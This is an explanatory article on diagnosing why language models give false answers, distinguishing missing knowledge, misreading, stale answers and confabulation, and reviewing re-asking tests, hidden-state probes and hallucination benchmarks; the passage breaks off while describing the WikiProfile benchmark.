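# Diagnosing why a language model gave a false answer: ignorance, misreading or confabulation

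## What can lie behind a false answer

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training on a very large body of writing sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The trained model answers a question by continuing the text. Many of its answers are right, but the false ones tend to read just as fluently. Researchers usually call such a false answer a hallucination, whatever its cause.

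The right fix for a false answer depends on its cause. A search engine can supply a fact the model never learned, but it helps much less when the model misreads text already in its context. If the model has learned the right answer but fails to produce it, rewording the question may be enough.

In an invented example, A chaired a company until 2021, B chaired it until 2024, and C has chaired it since. A model's training cutoff is in 2023, meaning its training data contains little or nothing from after that date. Someone now asks the model about the company.

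| Question | Answer | What happened | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chairs the company? | B | B held the post when the training data ended | Stale answer |
| Who chairs the company? | D, who never held the post | The model made the name up | Confabulation |
| Who chairs the company? | E, who chairs a firm with a similar name | The model answered about the other firm | Misreading |
| Who chaired the company in 2022? | A, then B when the user rewords the question | The model had stored B, but the first wording did not bring it out | Recall failure |

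Recall failure is a separate question, and it does not apply here. The model never stored C's appointment, so no wording of the present-tense question can get the model to recall C. This missing knowledge underlies B, D and E. Even if the model had read the company's name correctly, it could have answered C only by luck.

An odder case is a model that names A as the current chair. A once held the post, so the answer is out of date, but the training cutoff cannot explain the error because the training data continues for about two years after A left. The model also failed to produce B's name.

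An overseer (whoever is responsible for checking the model's work) can identify A and B as out of date from a dated list of the company's chairs. D and E are harder to tell apart because neither ever chaired this company, and the overseer would have to notice that a firm with nearly the same name exists. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) lists such entity confusion among the usual sources of error, along with misinterpreted context and biased training data.

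### Causes that hold at the same time

Ignorance, misreading and confabulation can all lie behind the same false answer, because they are different kinds of thing. Ignorance is a state, in this case not having stored that C is chair of the company. Misreading is a fault in processing the input. Confabulation is something a model does, often because it is ignorant. For example, a model might mistake the company for one with a similar name, have nothing stored about that company's chair either, and invent a name.

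A model that lacks information doesn't have to confabulate. It could say, for example, that it has no information from after 2023. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put trivia questions to two mid-sized open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, in many wordings. When the instructions asked only for an answer, the models gave a false answer every time, with no sign of doubt, on 36% of the questions they got wrong. When the researchers added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, and the share on which a model expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Their counting rule exaggerates the change somewhat, since a single hedged reply under any wording could move a question from one group to the other. Still, the models had the same weights, and so the same gaps in knowledge, in both conditions.

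Causes can also compound. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) sorts them by whether they arise in the data, during training or when the model answers, using categories that overlap by design. Gaps in the training data may do little harm until random sampling among likely next tokens turns them into a specific false claim.

### What counts as a confabulation

Doctors use the word "confabulation" for the false accounts some patients give to fill gaps in memory, without meaning to deceive anyone. Papers on language models have borrowed the word for quite different things.

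NIST, the US standards agency, uses "confabulation" most broadly in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). The term covers any false content that a system presents confidently, as well as output that diverges from the prompt or contradicts something earlier in the same exchange, so it includes both outdated answers and misreadings.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" only for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data was wrong.

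Kim and colleagues use nearly the opposite definition. They call an error a confabulation only if none of the rewordings, instructions or sampling settings they try corrects it. The sotorasib error would not qualify, because the model gives the right answer on some runs. The two definitions also disagree about a model that names B every time and never C. It is confabulating according to Kim and colleagues, who list the training cutoff as a typical cause, but not according to Farquhar and colleagues, because the answer is not arbitrary. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* combines two criteria, that the model answers without sufficient knowledge and that its answers are arbitrary or inconsistent from one run to the next.

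In what follows, a confabulation is a specific false answer that a model invents without stored support and presents as fact. Under this definition, B is a stale answer, not a confabulation. The definition depends on the answer's origin. Whether the answer varies between runs, or stays the same however the question is reworded, is evidence about that origin but not part of the definition. The drawback is that nobody can observe the origin directly, whereas anyone can run the tests that Farquhar and colleagues and Kim and colleagues include in their definitions.

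### When the training data was wrong

Suppose a trade directory once listed D as chair by mistake, and the page went into the training data. The model now answers D, as in the table, but it is repeating a falsehood it learned rather than inventing one. We can distinguish this case from a confabulation only by checking the training data.

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, went and looked. Their benchmark has 10,923 prompts in nine areas, among them code, biographies and scientific references. Programs split each response into single claims and check every claim against a reference source. From about 150,000 responses by 14 models the researchers drew samples of false claims, searched large collections of training text for them, and sorted them into three types:

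- Type A: the correct fact was in the training data, and the model still got it wrong.
- Type B: the training data contained the false claim, or contained a true one that the model took out of context.
- Type C: neither the correct fact nor the false claim was there, and the model over-generalised.

If the model answers D because it learned this from the misprinted directory, the error is Type B. If it answers D to a question about C and nothing in the training data supports that answer, the error is Type C. Naming A as the chair in 2022 is a Type A error, because the training data reported B's appointment. An error can be both Type A and Type B, since a large collection of text may contain both the truth and the falsehood. The researchers give the example of Barack Obama's birthplace, which appears in both accurate news reports and conspiracy sites.

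The mix of causes differed sharply by subject. When models wrote code that relied on nonexistent software packages, 38% to 72% of the invented package names, depending on the model, appeared in the training text. Many were real names used in the wrong place, such as those of private project modules, discontinued packages, or functions inside other packages. When models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the right one was commonly in the data. When models invented meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models usually had no visible source to copy from. Misreading appeared in the summarisation task, where models were given the source text. Of 100 unsupported statements by the better models, 83 came from mishandling that text and 17 from adding something to it.

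These figures rest on small samples (the 72% is 21 package names out of 29), and OLMo was the only model examined whose training data was disclosed. For the Llama and GPT models, the researchers searched public collections as stand-ins. Type A means that a fact was available to learn, but the model may have failed to store it (missing knowledge) or stored it and failed to retrieve it (a recall failure). Searching the training data cannot distinguish between the two, so some researchers look inside the model.

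### How a model recalls a fact

A model processes its input through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models discussed here. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. Two kinds of component update that list. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one token at a time and, in many models, seems to hold much of what training has stored. Each layer adds their outputs to what was there before:

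$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$, and $a_i^{(l)}$ and $m_i^{(l)}$ are the contributions from attention and the MLP. The model predicts the next word from the last token's hidden state at the top layer, so anything it stores about the company must reach that position before it can affect the answer.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the route for prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". They took about 1,200 prompts that each of two early open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, completed correctly, then disabled parts of the computation to see what broke. The process has three steps:

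1. Enrichment. Early layers add information about the subject to the hidden state of its last token. When the researchers translated GPT-2's hidden state for "Iron Man" into words, they got Marvel, Avenger and Stark, among others. Switching off the early MLPs cut the share of such related words by about 88%. Switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.
2. Transfer. Attention carries information to the last token: first the relation (being owned by someone), then, in the middle and upper layers, the subject. Blocking the path from the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.
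3. Extraction. In the upper layers, attention picks out the one attribute that fits the relation. For 68% of GPT-2's prompts, the final answer was already the top candidate in attention's output at some layer.

This division follows the restatement in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Geva and colleagues themselves treat passing on the relation as a separate step, and moving and extracting the subject's attribute as one operation. More important, they studied only correct answers, and a substantial share of those showed no clear extraction. Models also don't all store facts in the same place. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) examined 17 models. The early MLPs again stood out in the GPT and Llama families, but attention in the earliest layers mattered more in Qwen-based models.

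With those reservations, the three steps suggest where each cause could arise. A misreading could start before enrichment, if the model builds up the hidden state of the similarly named firm, or during transfer, if "founded" reaches the last token in place of "chaired". Missing knowledge would show at enrichment, because the early layers have no C to add. A recall failure would occur at extraction, if the model retrieves another name even though the enriched subject contains B. Stale answers and learned falsehoods can occur when every step works, because the stored fact is out of date or was never true.

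Confabulation would arise when the model completes the last step with little information about the subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) partly explains why the result sounds plausible. It describes "relation heads", which are attention heads that respond to the relation and hardly at all to the subject. Given "is chaired by", these heads would promote the names of people who chair things, whatever the company. Preliminary results in the paper suggest that the pattern is weaker in larger models.

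In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied wrong answers on a set of about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank queries. For each error, they checked whether the true answer ranked in the top 1% of the model's vocabulary in any of the MLP outputs at the subject. If it didn't, they classed the error as an enrichment failure; otherwise, they classed it as an extraction failure. Extraction failures made up 78% of errors in Llama-2 and 70% in Pythia, but only 33% in GPT-J. Enrichment failures tended to involve obscure subjects. In extraction failures, the subject was often more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one.

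The 1% bar is too loose to equate these with missing knowledge and recall failure, or to show that Llama-2 had stored the right answer in most of the cases it got wrong. For Llama-2 it allows 320 candidate tokens, and a common answer, such as the name of a large country, could be among them for many subjects even if the model had not stored the particular fact.

### Tools for reading hidden states

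Much of the evidence on diagnosis comes from a few standard tools, including the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read one property from hidden states. To build a probe for correctness, the researcher collects the hidden states behind, say, a thousand correct answers and a thousand false ones, then fits a weight to each number in a hidden state so that the weighted sum is high for one group and low for the other.

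A hidden state can also be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for every number in the list. A direction is a line in that space along which some property appears to vary, and a linear probe's weights define one. Steering means adding a direction $v$ to the hidden states while the model runs, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. A probe can pick up information in the hidden state that plays no part in producing the answer, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses that information. If steering changes the answer in the expected way, that is some reason to think the direction matters to the model's computation.

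The usual score for a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector scores a random false answer higher than a random correct one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC measures only ranking, so a good value doesn't determine where to set the alarm threshold or how many of the alarms will be false.

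Cheang and colleagues tested whether probes can detect from a model's hidden states that an answer is false. They first sorted Llama 3 8B's wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject of the question, which they measured by blocking attention from the subject's tokens and seeing how far the model's predictions shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination. An example is giving "Chicago" as the birthplace of Barack Obama, who has strong ties to the city but was born in Honolulu. They called the rest, about 84% of the errors, unassociated. Their example is a model that has nothing stored about a Brenda Johnston and gives "Portland" as her birthplace. The threshold is partly a convention, because many correct answers must also fall below the average for correct answers.

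Probes on the last token's hidden state distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the figure for associated errors was 0.69. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer did worse, at 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49, no better than guessing, for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on stored knowledge, and only incidentally whether the result is true. If that is right, such a probe has a fair chance of catching D when the model made the name up. It would probably score B much like a correct answer, because the model recalls B in the usual way, from a fact that was true when its training data ended.

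## Re-asking the question to see whether the model holds the answer

An overseer can ask the question again, with different wording or settings, and check whether the model gives the correct answer. Unlike reading hidden states, this doesn't require access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have. If a model wrongly names A as a company's chair in 2022 but correctly names B when the question is reworded, it has very probably stored B. The test works only on errors that someone has already caught, because without a reference answer the overseer can't tell which name is right.

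### Errors on questions the model can answer

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a procedure called WACK (Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge), which later work has built on. It separates false answers where the model lacks the knowledge (HK−) from those where the model has the knowledge but still errs (HK+). They ran it on three open models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B), using more than 20,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and more than 20,000 queries that people typed into Google, from Natural Questions.

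1. Ask the question after three worked examples with correct answers, and collect six replies. One is greedy, meaning that the model always picks the most likely next token. The other five are random samples at temperature 0.5, a setting that sometimes lets a less likely token through.
2. Look for the reference answer in each reply. If none of the six contains it, label the question HK−. If all six do, the question counts as "high knowledge". Set aside anything in between.
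3. Put each high-knowledge question again under an altered prompt. If the model now gets it wrong, label the error HK+.

Few questions fall between always right and never right. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the same three models, reports that Llama answered 66% of the TriviaQA questions correctly all six times, 31% never, and 3% sometimes. On Natural Questions the figures were 31%, 64% and 5%. The labels were also fairly stable when the WACK team varied the temperature, the number and length of replies, and the worked examples. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, eight such configurations agreed with one another 92% to 94% of the time on average. Agreement dropped to about 80% without worked examples, which is how most people use a chatbot.

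The altered prompts run from mild to harsh. The table gives the range across the three models, as a share of high-knowledge questions.

| Altered prompt | What it adds | HK+ on TriviaQA | HK+ on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | An instruction to be factual and precise | 4–5% | 8–12% |
| Persona | A chatty request for help, in the voice of some character | 4–6% | 9–13% |
| Alice-Bob | A story, with typos, about a weaker student who only needs to pass a test | 4–6% | 9–14% |
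| Snowballing | Three worked examples with false answers, such as Berlin as the capital of France | 11–18% | 16–24% |

Llama named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the neutral prompt, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be truthful and meticulously accurate. The three milder prompts came with one worked example instead of three, so some errors under those prompts may come from having fewer examples rather than from the added text. Either way, the model gave a wrong answer to a question it had just answered correctly six times. The follow-up used prompts that were modelled on ordinary user requests and that human raters judged neutral, and still found HK+ errors on 4% to 11% of high-knowledge questions.

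### Whether the labels predict what helps

If the two labels mark different causes, the two kinds of error should respond to different remedies. Simhi and colleagues tested this on 500 random errors of each kind by adding a sentence that told the model to answer factually and precisely, regardless of any problems in the text. Accuracy rose by 9 to 51 percentage points on HK+ errors, depending on the model, dataset and altered prompt, and by 1 to 3 points on HK− errors.

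Part of that gap follows from how the questions were sorted. The model answers every HK+ question correctly under a neutral prompt, so moving it back towards neutral conditions should help, whereas it has already failed six times on every HK− question.

*HACK* offers a check that doesn't rely on wording. The researchers calculated the difference between the model's average internal activations for false answers and for correct ones, then added it as a steering direction in 48 attention heads while the model ran. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help only where the model has stored the answer. On TriviaQA it corrected 13% to 21% of HK+ errors and 5% to 7% of HK− errors. This difference supports the labels, but the HK− corrections must be either lucky answers or stored facts that six attempts had missed. Steering also left about four in five HK+ errors uncorrected, so its failure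 to correct an error is little evidence that the model lacks the fact.

The WACK team also trained linear probes to sort answers into correct, HK+ and HK−, using the hidden state at the last token of the answer. With equal numbers of each, guessing would score 33%. The probes reached 60% to 70% for errors from the snowballing prompt and around 50% for the milder ones, which is well above chance but far too low to diagnose a single answer. A simpler probe, which only had to tell HK+ errors from correct answers, lost about 5 points of accuracy on average when trained on one altered prompt and tested on another, so the signal it uses isn't wholly specific to one kind of prompt. For Mistral under the snowballing prompt, a probe could predict HK+ errors from the question alone, before the model answered.

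HK+ errors, which a model makes despite knowing the answer, differ considerably between models. Among the questions that two models could both answer, their HK+ errors overlapped by only 0.1 to 0.36, where 1 means identical sets. Models seem to have more of their ignorance in common. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. The sets of facts that models from different families failed to produce overlapped by 0.75 to 0.91, and the sets they reliably produced overlapped by 0.16 to 0.61. Much of the overlap in ignorance arises because each model failed on 67% to 93% of the facts. Still, one model's failures predicted another's 4 to 22 percentage points better than assuming that the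 other model failed on every fact. An overseer could use a second model for a rough first guess at what the first has never learned, but would have to test each model separately for HK+ errors.

### Recoverable and unrecovered errors

WACK starts with questions the model answers correctly and then provokes errors. An overseer usually starts with a false answer and wants to know whether the model could have given the right one. WACK is of little help with this because it excludes questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong under the same prompt.

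The rule that Kim and colleagues propose is built for this case. Let $c_0$ be the original prompt and $\mathcal{V}(Q)$ a set of variants of question $Q$: paraphrases that add no hints, different instructions, and different decoding settings (how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities). The model's reply under condition $c$ is $r(c)$. If $r(c_0)$ is correct, there is no error to explain. Otherwise the question gets one of three labels, with $c$ ranging over the original prompt and all its variants:

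- Semantic illusion: $\exists c:\ \text{correct}(r(c)) = 1$. At least one condition produces the correct answer.
- Expressed uncertainty: $\forall c:\ \text{correct}(r(c)) = 0$ and $\exists c:\ \text{unc}(r(c)) = 1$. No condition produces the correct answer, and under at least one the model declines to answer or admits doubt.
- Confabulation: $\forall c:\ \text{correct}(r(c)) = 0$ and $\text{unc}(r(c)) = 0$. The model gives a wrong answer without any sign of doubt under every condition.

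The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah's ark. Plainer names for the two kinds of hallucination are "recoverable error" and "unrecovered error". These names describe what happened in the test and avoid confusion with "confabulation" in the sense of an invented answer.

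The full test is large. Thirty paraphrases, three instructions and five decoding settings make 450 conditions per question, or 600 with a fourth instruction that invites the model to say "I don't know". Most of these conditions seem unnecessary. When Kim and colleagues drew smaller sets from their 30 paraphrases, about ten were enough to give nearly the same labels as all 30, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.8. This suggests that ten paraphrases can replace 30 similar ones, but not that the 30 were varied enough, because the smaller sets were compared only with the full set. Decoding settings also affected the labels less than one might expect. Llama produced identical text across settings only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time.

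A rewording might also leak the answer. To check, the researchers compared the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer $A$ after a variant $V$ with its probability after the original question:

$$\Delta I = \log P(A \mid V) - \log P(A \mid Q)$$

The differences centred near zero for both recoverable and unrecovered errors, so the paraphrases didn't generally make the correct answer more likely. Recoverable errors weren't necessarily easy to recover, either. In the median case, Gemma gave the correct answer on 17% of the paraphrases (about five out of thirty) and Llama on 13% (about four).

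The instruction that invites "I don't know" turned most unrecovered errors into expressed uncertainty but barely changed the recoverable share, which was 64% with the instruction and 62% without it. Most errors that seem persistent under one set of instructions are therefore guesses that an added sentence can prevent. How often a model answers "I don't know" can also depend on the language. In tests by Aijaz and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B gave some form of that answer for 52% of the facts it failed to produce in Arabic and 5% of those it failed to produce in English.

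### How existing methods fare on each kind

Kim and colleagues then re-ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The methods saw only the original question, never the variants or the labels. Those that rely on uncertainty estimates corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged and 2% to 4% of the unrecovered ones. Methods that bring in outside knowledge did best on unrecovered errors but corrected only about 20%. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added material often lacked the missing fact. As with WACK, the sorting explains only part of the gap in correction rates. A question counts as recoverable only if some change of conditions has already fixed it, but the gap also appears in methods that never reword anything.

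The detection results were less clear. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed, on average, 34% of unrecovered errors and 36% of recoverable ones when the labels came from answer-only instructions. When the label set also included the invitation to say "I don't know", they missed 50% of the few errors that stayed unrecovered. Results varied widely between detectors, with standard deviations of 25 to 34 percentage points. The detectors gave their highest scores to questions on which the model expresses uncertainty under at least one condition. A detector can therefore perform well overall by catching cases where a small change of instruction would have made the model admit ignorance.

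Results also depended on the type of signal each method used. Methods that read hidden states detected unrecovered errors better than recoverable ones. Methods that compare several sampled answers, such as semantic entropy, corrected recoverable errors best. Methods that rely on uncertainty in the model's own output did best on expressed uncertainty and worst on unrecovered errors, which by definition contain no admission of doubt.

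Researchers rarely report such results by type. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They then examined 31 papers that defined it as a factual error, confident or not, and took some account of uncertainty. Fourteen concluded that the model needed new knowledge, at least in part, and most of those had never checked whether the error survived rewording. The team also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Twenty-three agreed that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said they had done so in their own work. Nineteen picked the availability of knowledge as an important way to classify hallucinations, more than picked any other.

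### One question under both rules

In one example, the question is "Who chaired the company in 2022?" and the correct answer is B. The two rules often label the same behaviour differently.

| What the model does | Simhi and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Names A in all six replies to the neutral prompt, but B under 5 of 30 paraphrases | HK− (lacks the knowledge) | Recoverable error |
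| Names A in its greedy reply and three samples, and B in two samples | Set aside | Recoverable error |
| Names B in all six replies, but A when the prompt adds a persona | HK+ (errs despite knowledge) | No error if the neutral prompt is the original; recoverable if the persona prompt is |
| Never names B, and once says it doesn't know | HK− | Expressed uncertainty |
| Never names B, and never shows doubt | HK− | Unrecovered error |

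The conflict in the top row is the most serious because the two labels call for different remedies. The remedy for HK− is to look the fact up, while the remedy for a recoverable error is to reword the question. This conflict could also be common. If each attempt has a 15% chance of producing B, about the median for recoverable errors, then six independent attempts will all miss 38% of the time ($0.85^6 \approx 0.38$). WACK's six attempts share one wording, so they probably vary less than independent attempts and would all miss more often.

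The third row depends on which prompt counts as the original. For an overseer, it's simply the prompt that produced the false answer. In a benchmark, the designer chooses it, and that choice can make a model look more or less prone to recoverable errors.

### Lucky hits and missed answers

Both rules treat a correct answer as evidence of knowledge, but a model can also hit on one by guessing. Suppose the model has stored nothing about the chair and picks at random from fifty plausible executives, so that each attempt has a 2% chance of success. The chance of at least one hit in $n$ independent attempts is

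$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $n = 30$, this comes to about 45%, so nearly half of such questions would count as recoverable even though the model doesn't hold the answer. With ten attempts, the figure would be 18%. The full grid of 450 conditions gives more chances of a hit than the 30 paraphrases suggest, but the attempts aren't independent, because the same wording at a slightly different temperature often gives the same reply. If they were independent, a hit would be almost certain.

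Re-asking can also miss a stored answer. If the model has stored B but produces it on only 2% of attempts, there is a 55% chance that none of thirty attempts will produce it, and the error will be recorded as unrecovered. The number of correct answers alone can't distinguish a stored fact that the model produces 2% of the time from a guess that is right 2% of the time.

Counting hits is more informative than looking for a single one. A model with a 2% guessing rate gets two or more hits in thirty attempts 12% of the time, but four or more only 0.3% of the time. The median recoverable error in the experiments of Kim and colleagues had four or five hits, so guessing at that rate is unlikely to explain it. But the guessing rate depends on the question. A model choosing blindly among seven continents is right 14% of the time, which would also give it about four hits in thirty. On a yes-or-no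 question, guessing would recover almost any error. Before interpreting a hit, the overseer needs some idea of how many answers would be plausible to a model that knew nothing.

Other researchers use thresholds. Aijaz and colleagues call a fact known if at least 75% of eight samples are correct, weak if at least 25% are, and unknown otherwise, so a fact with only one correct answer in eight is unknown. *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) labels knowledge as missing when average accuracy is 0.20 or less, and raises that limit to 0.30 if the answers look like random guesses. For multiple-choice tests, *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) proposes requiring several correct answers to the same question. A model guessing at random among five options gets at least one right in ten attempts 89% of the time, at least six right 0.6% of the time,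 and all ten right about one time in ten million.

Using a threshold means that rarely recalled facts are classed as ignorance, and the labels can change when the model is sampled again. When Aijaz and colleagues drew fresh samples, 98.9% of the "unknown" labels stayed the same, but only 59.6% of the "weak" labels did. The finding that a model almost never produces a fact is therefore much more reliable than the finding that it sometimes does.

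Looking more closely at the replies doesn't remove the problem of luck. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) models a multiple-choice test in which the model knows a fraction $K$ of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance $c$ of guessing right. Its accuracy is $a = K + (1-K)c$, and a fraction $(1-K)c/a$ of its correct answers are lucky. A signal taken from the model's output might rank every known answer above every wrong one, but between lucky and unlucky guesses it can do no better than chance. The best possible AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones is therefore

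$$1 - \frac{(1-K)\,c}{2a}$$

If the model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random from four options, its accuracy is 70%, one in seven of its correct answers is luck, and the ceiling is about 0.93. Real models also have partial knowledge, so dividing answers into known and guessed is a simplification.

### How grading and settings change the label

Some apparent errors are correct answers in the wrong format. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 TriviaQA questions that, under exact-match grading, a base model answered correctly and a further trained version of it got wrong. In 77% of them, the trained model's answer was marked wrong because of its format or wordiness. A prompt with four worked examples recovered 90% of the 300. In a re-asking test graded by exact match, a formatting error could therefore look like a recall failure followed by recovery.

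How often matching mislabels replies depends on the test. In *HACK*, a manual check of forty supposed hallucinations found only one correct answer that exact matching had rejected. Aijaz and colleagues used a looser match that accepts alternative names, and estimated that it still mislabelled 5% to 13% of replies, mostly by rejecting correct ones.

Changing the model's settings can matter more than asking more times. Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often switch this on or off. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared both modes in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on factual questions, most of which needed no reasoning in the ordinary sense. They sampled up to 100 answers per question. Switching reasoning on raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer for every model and dataset,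 and in some cases nearly doubled it. A model that gives no correct answer in a hundred attempts with reasoning off can therefore still give one with reasoning on.

The gain is smaller for obscure facts. Aijaz and colleagues found that turning on reasoning in Gemma 4 12B raised the share of facts they classed as known from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic, and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English.

Kim and colleagues treat the unrecovered share as an upper bound on how much knowledge is out of reach, because adding conditions can move a question from unrecovered to recoverable but never back. But the share can underestimate how many facts the model never stored. Some questions about such facts will leave the unrecovered group because the model happens to produce the right answer, and others because it responds that it doesn't know.

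### What the labels leave open about the cause

The model never stored C, the correct answer to the present-tense question "Who chairs the company?" It might name B (a stale answer), repeat D from the misprinted directory (a learned falsehood) or invent a new name on each run (a confabulation). All three count as unrecovered errors unless the model guesses C by chance or expresses doubt. The overseer can tell them apart only by examining the wrong answers, which the labels don't reflect. A list of former chairs would identify B as stale, and a name that changes from run to run suggests confabulation.

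Kim and colleagues didn't apply this test to their labels. They excluded questions that depend on events after the training cutoff from their candidates for recoverable errors, and they didn't label stale answers separately among the unrecovered errors.

A model may also have stored a fact that it never gives when re-asked. Aijaz and colleagues argue that their unknown facts are mostly missing from the model, because 91% to 98% of them never appeared in eight samples and probes could tell known from unknown facts before the model answered. Neither finding rules out that a fact is stored but very hard to recall, as they partly concede. The balance between missing facts and unrecalled ones may be quite different for better-known material. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) conclude that leading models store nearly all the facts in their benchmark but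 often fail to recall them.

Recoverable errors also have more than one cause. A correct answer under new wording usually counts as a sign that the model holds the fact but retrieves it unreliably. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) treats the reverse case, a right answer that turns wrong under a paraphrase, in the same way, on the grounds that nobody can directly determine what a model knows. But the first wording may have led the model to confuse the company with its near-namesake, and the second may have prevented the mix-up. In that case, the model answers B because it has read the question properly, and its recall was never at fault. Rewording fixes the answer either way, but an overseer would need to know the cause to prevent the next error.

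### Questions with the cause built in

Another approach is to choose questions so that the gap in the model's knowledge is fixed before anyone asks. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, built a set of 3,000 questions in four equal groups:

- Fabricated entities: questions about people, places, organisations, concepts or works that the researchers made up.
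- Events after the cutoff: questions about things that became true only after the model's training data ended.
- Very obscure facts: true but rarely mentioned details, with a source for each.
- Withheld context: questions about a supplied document from which the researchers had blacked out the one passage containing the answer.

The researchers put the questions to 14 models with search and extended reasoning switched off, and scored each model from 0 to 1. The score gives a weight of 0.30 to the share of replies that decline or hedge, 0.45 to the share that avoid a flat false statement, and 0.25 to how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy when it answers. Scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. The researchers acknowledge that the weights are a value judgement, but the ranking changed little when they dropped either of the first two parts.

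The results by group are more useful for diagnosis. Models that did well on fabricated entities also tended to do well on recent events and obscure facts, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.95. Performance on withheld context had no detectable link to any of these. For example, Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on fabricated entities but first on withheld context. Recognising that a document lacks an answer may well be a different skill from recognising a gap in one's own knowledge, although with only 14 models the correlations are too imprecise to settle it.

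For questions with withheld context, the researchers also ran a control in which they restored the missing passage and asked again. Across 3,624 pairs, the models held back on 96.6% of the questions with the passage missing, answered 99.2% correctly with it restored, and did both on 95.8%. Blanket refusal therefore can't explain the result. The other groups had no such control, so a model could score well on fabricated entities partly by refusing questions about real ones too. The automatic grading also underestimated, by about 14 percentage points compared with human coders, how often models declined or hedged.

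The design guarantees ignorance only for the fabricated entities and the blacked-out passages, which rule out a correct answer by construction. Models gave unhedged correct answers to 23.6% of the very obscure questions, so a false answer there might still be a recall failure. The figure was 4.8% for events after the cutoff, and some of those answers could be good guesses.

Even then, the design establishes only what the model doesn't know, not how it produced its answer. A model that describes an invented institute may have made up the description or confused the institute with a real one. A false answer about a recent event may be outdated or made up. Such questions do provide a set of errors that cannot be, or are unlikely to be, failures of recall. A test for stored knowledge should find none behind these errors. If it does, the rate at which it does so gives an estimate of its false-positive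 rate on other questions.

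## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model that keeps failing a question may still have stored the answer. To tell missing knowledge from failed recall, researchers need a test that is easier than an ordinary question for a model that has stored the fact. One such test gives the model the context in which the fact probably appeared during training. Others supply part of the answer, or read the model's hidden states instead of its output.

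### Completing the original passage

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts, around the first of these ideas. Each fact links two things named in the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia page. The first one mentioned is the subject, and the other is the object. In one example, the subject is the Scottish band Love and Money and the object is Bobby Paterson, the bassist who helped form it.

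To test whether a model has stored the fact, the researchers cut the passage off just before the object, leaving a median of about 100 words. In one task, the model continues the text. In the other, it answers a question placed after the same text, because models trained to chat don't always continue a passage as expected. Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, and two reversed questions ask for the band. In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other is worded as a user might type it.

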